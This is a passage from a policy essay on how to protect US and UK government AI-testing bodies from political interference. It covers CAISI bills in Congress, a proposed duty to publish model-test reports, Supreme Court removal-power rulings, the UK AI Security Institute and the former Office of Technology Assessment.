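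These are good reasons to delay a report or leave out details, but not to withhold every assessment of American models. Testers could keep their prompts secret and still reveal that they got past a model's safeguards in six hours. The administration has also been secretive about its own procedures. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

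During the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, the British government reassured people for years that beef was safe to eat. In 1996 it announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in humans. An official inquiry led by Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, since it had believed the risk was remote. But the inquiry called the campaign of reassurance, which was meant to prevent an alarmist reaction, a mistake. Even officials who sincerely believe a danger is small can keep the public from seeing evidence that they are wrong.

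### What the bills in Congress would change

Because a commerce secretary set up CAISI, another could close it. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill was introduced on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. It had apparently not become law by November, when the centre was still using the name CAISSI.

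The much broader Great American AI Act began as a 269-page draft that would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. Transformer reported in July that this provision had left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its drafters have instead tried to pass parts of it separately. One is the FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and transparency that *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger draft. It was introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

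Writing the centre into law would prevent a secretary from abolishing it by order. Congress could also ask why the centre had failed to do something the law required. But legislation would not necessarily have protected Burns. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

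The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million for the centre, and the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. An authorisation sets out what Congress may spend, but the money has to be provided in a separate law. The $20 million would double the centre's regular appropriation but is less than the $27 million the president has requested. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule limited the bill to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the Science Committee put off further funding changes.

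The higher figure would cover the $84 million that IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI needs. The money would pay for more testers and computing power, which would make correct measurements more likely. But it would not make anyone use the results, and a president or Congress that disliked them could cut the budget the following year.

The two measures also deal differently with the centre's place in government. The draft Great American AI Act would move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license private auditors. The AI Security and Innovation Act asks for a study of whether to move it to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered other departments:

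| New home | What it would offer | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Scientists with security clearances and large computers | Its laboratories work closely with AI companies |
| War | Military expertise and classified facilities | It buys AI and is in a legal dispute with Anthropic |
| State | Experience of negotiating with other countries | It has little technical capacity for testing models |

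The strongest argument for moving the testers out of the Commerce Department is that its main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in American products. A move could give the testers better facilities or a more sympathetic boss, but it would not make them independent of the White House, because the president can dismiss the head of any of these departments.

### A duty to publish

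A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would keep the centre in NIST and have it rely on information that is public or that companies volunteer. Each company would decide which of its material was confidential, and only that company and the centre could see it. The NIST director could choose whether to release combined results that did not identify their sources. The limit on access might keep company secrets from White House staff, but it might also keep those secrets from agencies that need to prepare for an attack.

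A duty to publish would help more. Congress could require a public report on every frontier model the centre tests, within 60 days of the model's release. Officials could withhold details for reasons listed in the law, such as instructions for making a weapon or a flaw the company had not yet fixed. A named official would have to sign each deletion, and the relevant congressional committees would receive the full version.

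The deadline matters because it would make a missing report informative. When CAISI publishes nothing about any American model, people can't infer anything about a particular model from the lack of a report. If CAISI had to report on every model it tested, a missing report would be a warning. For the same reason, companies disclose good results when buyers are suspicious of silence. This works only if outsiders know which models CAISI has tested, so the law should also require it to publish that list.

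A fixed publication schedule can make it harder for a president to suppress unwelcome findings, as American employment statistics show. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, which he claimed without evidence was rigged. He could remove her easily, but the bureau had already published the figures that morning, on a date it had announced long before. A president could still appoint someone who would change the methods. Economists who know the series well would have a good chance of noticing, but few people outside government could check CAISI's results in the same way.

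A duty to publish could also lead testers to write vaguer reports or avoid difficult questions. Congress could reduce that risk by specifying what each report must contain, including how long the testers had, what access the company gave them and what they could not test.

### What the Supreme Court has left of independence

Congress could once protect an agency by putting it under several commissioners whom the president could remove only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it rejected the same protection for the single head of a powerful agency.

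*Trump v. Slaughter* arose after the president dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 without claiming that she had neglected her duties. The Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case. After *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer count on being able to protect people who write and enforce rules from dismissal without cause. The court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case because of its unusual structure and history, but a new AI agency could not easily claim the same history.

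If Congress created a five-member AI commission, a president who disliked its decisions might be able to replace the members. The commission could still hold public votes and publish dissents, which would make interference more visible, but its members would know that their jobs depended on the White House.

An office that only tests and reports might be easier to protect. In *Seila Law*, the court left open the possibility of protecting lower-ranking officials who have limited duties and no power to make policy. A chief tester appointed by the commerce secretary might qualify, although a court could decide otherwise. Giving the tester the power to license auditors or block a model would weaken the case for protection. Congress may therefore have to choose between protecting the tester and granting such powers, unless it gives them to a separate official.

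### Britain's institute inside a ministry

UK AISI has no more legal independence than CAISI. It is part of DSIT, and no statute protects its existence, leadership or right to publish. In February 2025 the technology secretary changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers were entitled to make this political decision about what experts should study.

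Ministers have otherwise supported the AI Security Institute. It still publishes its own measurements, including comparisons of open and closed models, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. These connections give the institute influence that CAISI lacks, but a less sympathetic minister could stop its reports without asking Parliament.

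Britain has given other experts more protection. After the BSE crisis, Parliament moved food safety from the ministry that also promoted farming to the Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000 and is run by a board. Ministers can reject the agency's advice, but the law lets the agency publish it, so the public can find out when they do.

The chancellor needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances. If a similar rule covered UK AISI, a minister could not remove its director after four days without persuading MPs. A governing party with a majority on the committee might still agree, but it would have to explain why.

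### Experts who work for the legislature

A legislature can also employ its own experts. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on science and technology from the early 1970s until 1995. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties so that neither could control it alone. The board could issue subpoenas. OTA's staff usually combined existing research with advice from outside panels, which included people from industry.

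OTA could contradict a president because it did not work for him. Ronald Reagan wanted a system to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), OTA warned of a significant chance that the system's software would fail catastrophically in its first wartime use. Nobody could fully test the system under realistic conditions beforehand. Pentagon officials kept some of the report secret, but OTA published the rest.

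However, a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, when the office cost about $22 million a year. Some members saw it as biased, and others complained that its reports arrived too late to be useful. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it again. GAO has expanded its own work on technology since 2019. Its head is unusually well protected, serving a 15-year term and removable only by Congress.

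A revived OTA could read CAISI's full reports, question its testers in private and tell Congress if a public version left out something important. This would require far fewer specialists than a second testing centre. The office could not order a company to change a model, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give an official it can remove the power to carry out laws. It would have to work much faster than the old OTA, whose major studies often took more than a year. Developers release models every few weeks, so short reviews of individual tests would be more useful to Congress than long studies.
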